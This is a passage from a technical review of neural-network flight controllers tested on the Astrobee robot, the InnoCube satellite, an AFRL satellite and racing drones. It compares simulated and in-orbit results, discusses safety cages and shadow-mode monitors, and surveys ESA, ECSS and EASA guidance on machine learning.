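The hardware tests that Hobbs and colleagues describe drove real reaction wheels, but did not yet include deliberate faults or measure the force the actuators produced. A controller could therefore pass them without being tested on a wheel that responds late, a problem that occurred on one of the flights described below.

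### A flying robot inside the space station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres on a side, that uses electric fans to move through the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network from the US Naval Research Laboratory flew one for about seven minutes on 27 May 2025. The network received the robot's velocity, its rate of turn and its distance from the target position and orientation, and commanded a force and a torque in response.

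The team trained the network in simulated weightlessness, with random target positions and orientations and, in some experiments, random changes in mass. They then tested it in NASA's own Astrobee simulator, which used different physics software. This helped check whether the network had come to rely on peculiarities of the simulator it was trained in. In the simulated station, the network slightly overshot when undocking and ended with a significant orientation error. NASA's conventional controller overshot less and had a smaller orientation error.

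The team then ran the network on a real Astrobee gliding on air bearings over a granite table 2 metres square. The robot moved 30 centimetres with some sideways drift and unwanted rotation, but stayed within the limits for success. A companion paper, *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (2025), reports that the network also coped with changes in the robot's mass during table tests. A robot on a table can only slide in two directions and turn about one axis, so the first test of the other three kinds of motion on real hardware took place in the station.

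The flight consisted of eight manoeuvres. The robot undocked, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre, and twice lined up with its dock and tried to enter it. The first docking attempt failed. When the position error exceeded a set threshold, onboard software switched to NASA's conventional controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started the second attempt, and the robot docked while its signal to the ground was lost.

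Chapin and colleagues could not establish the cause of the failure. They suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its position, related to the station's movement. If so, the network may have produced a reasonable output from a wrong input, as Schiaparelli's software did when it used a wrong orientation. Simulations that used accurate position estimates would not have exposed the problem.

The takeover worked, though under easy conditions. The robot was weightless, was moving slowly and could safely stay where it was, whereas a lander's backup can't keep the lander safe by holding it in place.

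Chapin and colleagues plot the errors for the undocking as an example, but do not tabulate them for all eight manoeuvres. The network was less accurate than a simulation of the conventional controller, but met Astrobee's criteria. All the manoeuvres were short, and none was meant to leave the training region. The companion paper states a belief that its other simulated results would also have held up on the station if there had been time to test them. There is good reason to doubt this, because one of the two docking attempts failed and nobody could determine why.

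### A satellite with unreliable wheels

InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite built by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin, turns by changing the speed of three reaction wheels. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes flights, starting in October 2025, in which a neural network commanded those wheels once a second. An earlier European project was meant to have a network adjust a conventional controller's commands on the OPS-SAT satellite, but the full closed loop was tested only in simulation and on the ground.

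The InnoCube network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. It trained in a simulator for more than a billion steps of one second each. The simulator varied, by up to 15 per cent, how hard the satellite was to turn about each axis. It also varied the orbit, the starting rotation and the disturbance from the satellite's own magnetism. To make the sensor noise realistic, the team recorded data from a ground copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber, then increased the measured noise by 20 per cent.

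A monitor called a safety cage would shut the network down if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis or broke one of several other limits. There was no second controller to take over, so the satellite would drift until people on the ground reset it. Drifting is safe for InnoCube because it has solar panels on every long side and generates enough power even while tumbling. The cage never had to intervene.

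The team also tightened the limits for the first flight, on 30 October 2025. Operators supervised it live during a ground-station pass of at most 12 minutes. They restricted the wheels to about a seventh of the torque available in training, a limit the network had never trained with. The network still brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target about every axis in 114 seconds. The team then retrained the network with the flight limits included, doubled the torque allowance and let the satellite run lists of commands on its own for up to 15 minutes.

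In December, the retrained network flew two sets of turns, and the satellite's conventional controller flew the same two sets for comparison. A turn counted as complete once the error about each axis had stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds:

| Set of turns | Completed by the network | Network's average time in orbit | Network's average time in simulation | Completed by the conventional controller |
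|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, six of them identical 120-degree turns | 7 of 7 | 66 s | 34 s | 3 of 7 |
| Six from varied orientations | 6 of 6 | 87 s | 50 s | 2 of 6 |

The last column does not show that networks point satellites better than conventional controllers do. InnoCube's main mission only required pointing to within 17 degrees, so its designers tuned the conventional controller by hand without aiming for high accuracy. That controller completed every turn when the team relaxed the limit to 2 degrees.

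More important here, the turns took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long in orbit as in simulation, although the final accuracy carried over. The six identical turns took 36 to 38 seconds in simulation and 44 to 96 seconds in orbit.

The wheels probably caused much of this. They sometimes did not respond to commands at low speeds, and their measured speed could suddenly jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute when their real speed had not changed. Each wheel could also stay still for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and the delay varied each time. The simulator included none of these behaviors. The network recovered because it kept measuring and correcting the remaining error, and had enough time to do so.

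A wheel that responded 20 seconds late delayed InnoCube's turn but did no damage, whereas a one-second delay was enough to crash the lander in the braking example. The flights show that feedback can compensate for actuator faults missing from the simulator, but only when the task can be finished late.

### How accurate, and how close to the edge

The team measured InnoCube's errors against the same orientation estimate that the network used. The software calculated this estimate by adding up gyroscope readings. The satellite has no star tracker, and the experiments did not use its sun sensors. An uncorrected gyroscope drift of 0.01 degrees per second would leave the satellite 1.2 degrees off after two minutes, and the recorded error would not show it. Djebko and colleagues are clear that they were testing the control, not the satellite's knowledge of its true orientation.

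One turn, on 13 December, began slightly outside the starting conditions used in training. The satellite was rotating at 6.2 degrees per second about one axis, while the training flights had started at no more than 5. All three wheels also started at different times. The network completed the turn in 58 seconds. This result is encouraging because the turn combined an unfamiliar start with an unfamiliar fault, but it was only one turn. The satellite had probably rotated that fast in the middle of many training flights, so the state itself may not have been new.

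Orientation is also easier to cover in training than position. The range of directions a satellite can point is limited, so random training targets can span all of it, but a lander can always start higher, further away or faster than it did in training.

The controller succeeded in all 13 turns, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That bound assumes that the turns were independent and typical of future ones. The flights are better evidence about the simulator than about the controller's reliability, because they revealed several kinds of wheel behaviour that the simulator did not model.

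### Monitors that only watched

In 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) used a neural network to turn a military satellite. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) reports that the network pointed the satellite at its target within one orbit while avoiding hazardous conditions. The article calls this the first time an AI system had directly controlled an essential function of a spacecraft, but InnoCube was an earlier case.

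Hobbs and colleagues' case study, apparently of the same flight, grew out of the AFRL programme that also set up the docking tasks described earlier. The network chose waypoints, intermediate targets for lower layers of control to follow, whereas InnoCube's network commanded the wheels directly. Using waypoints leaves more of the job to conventional software, so a bad command from the network may do less harm, but the flight provides less evidence about whether a network can control the actuators.

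The satellite carried two monitors. A "watchdog" checked for unverified situations and could propose switching to a backup. A set of guardrails checked the satellite's state and the network's commands against safety limits. Both ran in *shadow mode*, recording what they would have done without being able to take control.

Shadow mode is a sensible way to measure how often a monitor raises false alarms, but it can't show whether a takeover would succeed. If the monitor signals for a takeover after 100 seconds, the network keeps flying, so the later data show how the network flew, not how the backup would have flown. Testing the takeover requires handing over control, as Astrobee's software did.

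Infobae doesn't report pointing errors or the number of manoeuvres, so the flight can't be compared with InnoCube's. Another learned controller may have flown that year. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) announced a test on a satellite in low Earth orbit in August. But an "AI pilot" may not be a learned controller, since it could plan tasks and leave the steering to conventional software.

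### What racing drones can test

Racing a drone demands much more of a network than flying any of these satellites did. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a race that the A2RL league held in April 2025 in a hall 100 metres long and 30 wide. Drones from several teams flew two laps through 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. They could not use outside positioning systems, so each drone had to work out where it was from its own sensors. A small neural network steered the MonoRace drone by commanding its motors directly. The drone won the time trial for AI teams and the knockout races against human pilots.

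Such a drone flies close to the limits of its motors, where small modelling errors matter. A rotor's thrust grows roughly with the square of its speed, so if a weak battery lowers the top speed by 10 per cent, the maximum thrust falls by 19 per cent. A network trained to fly as fast as possible uses full thrust much of the time, which leaves it no spare thrust to make up the loss. The lunar lander with a weak engine has the same problem.

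Motors also take time to respond. Suppose a simulator changes thrust instantly, while the real motors complete 63 per cent of a change in 0.05 seconds and approach the rest gradually. If the drone is commanded to accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared and nothing corrects the error, after one second it will be about 0.95 metres short of its simulated position. The distance from the centre of a racing gate to its edge is only 0.75 metres. A lag of this size would also use up much of the delay that the quadcopter networks in the earlier stability study could tolerate, which was between 0.02 and 0.14 seconds.

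Engineers can measure these effects on the drone, add them to the simulator and retrain the network. They can also randomly vary the motors' strength and response speed during training, or give the network the difference between the real and predicted forces as an extra input, as in the drone flights that Izzo and colleagues reviewed. These methods all carry over to spacecraft, as does the experience of running a small network on a small processor.

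The success rates from drone racing can't be applied to spacecraft. In the time trial, each team had 15 minutes and only its fastest time counted, so a crash on one attempt did not cancel a good time on another. The knockout races are closer to a landing, because a crash can end the contest, but there were only three rounds. A drone has plenty of thrust for its weight and passes a gate every few seconds, which gives it a fresh fix on its position. A spacecraft's engine may need minutes to correct a small error, and the craft gets lighter as it burns propellant.

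The race also put *MonoRace* in a situation outside its training, when four drones flew together. It was skilled at flying through gates, but it came third because its designers had given it no way of avoiding the other drones.

### What current guidance asks for

An entry and landing system has to work on its first flight, and engineers have no way to validate it in steps, as the AI4GNC Consortium notes in *Artificial intelligence techniques for GNC design, implementation, and verification* (2022), a study for the European Space Agency. The consortium also warns that Monte Carlo tests may miss important cases, because a small change in a network's input can produce a completely different output and because engineers rarely know the true probabilities of the conditions they are sampling.

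The warning about small changes is based on research into image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs. A guidance network with five or seven inputs has much less room to react unexpectedly to a small change, but the sideways-offset example showed that it still can.

The study concludes that controllers based on an explicit model are generally easier to verify, while deep reinforcement learning can offer better performance and more flexibility. The choice depends on priorities. The study's scoring of learning methods gave 30 per cent of the weight to performance, 20 per cent each to explainability, the need for training data and the ability to generalise, and 10 per cent to ease of running on board. Ease of verification had no separate weight, although it might decide whether a mission could use the controller at all. To validate networks, the consortium used reachability analysis and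 a method that bounds the effect of parts that are hard to model exactly.

ESA, national agencies and industry associations develop Europe's space standards together through ECSS. Hedegaard explains in *Advancing the European Space Industry with AI* that ECSS's existing software standards do not easily accommodate machine learning. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) therefore advises on choosing and checking data, training and testing models, and using the trained model inside a safety cage. InnoCube's team followed the handbook when they built their cage. They listed the ways the controller could fail, judged how serious each failure would be, and set limits on the wheels and the satellite's rotation accordingly.

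The handbook concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning. Its advice on data fits behavioural cloning well, because behavioural cloning is a form of supervised learning. The advice fits the three controllers flown in space less well, because they learned from their own simulated flights instead of prepared examples. For them, an engineer would have to examine the simulator, the random variations and the reward in place of a dataset. ESA has a project to add verification methods to the handbook, but none of the project's three test cases involves steering a spacecraft. They are finding anomalies in satellite data, navigating by camera and observing the Earth.

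EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, uses the term *operational design domain* for the set of conditions in which a learned component is designed to work. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to list the parameters that define those conditions, give their ranges and show that the data cover them. A lander's operating region is a similar concept. For HAKUTO-R, such a list could have included sudden changes in ground height.

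As the hovering lander example showed, the domain has to specify both the ranges and which combinations of values within them can occur. The tests have to cover those combinations. The concept paper deals with systems that assist people or work alongside them, so it would not fully cover a network that lands a craft by itself.

None of these documents binds the designer of a guidance network. The ESA study is research, the ECSS handbook is supporting material for the standards, and EASA's paper is guidance for aircraft. An ECSS standard, however, becomes binding when a customer writes it into a contract. ECSS (2025) lists a standard on the engineering, verification and validation of machine-learning software, marked "N", probably for new.

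Whoever was responsible for the hardware set the rules that mattered for the learned controllers that have flown. NASA checks any change to Astrobee's software on the granite table before it allows a flight. InnoCube's operators tightened the safety limits shortly before the first test, and the team had to retrain its network to meet them.
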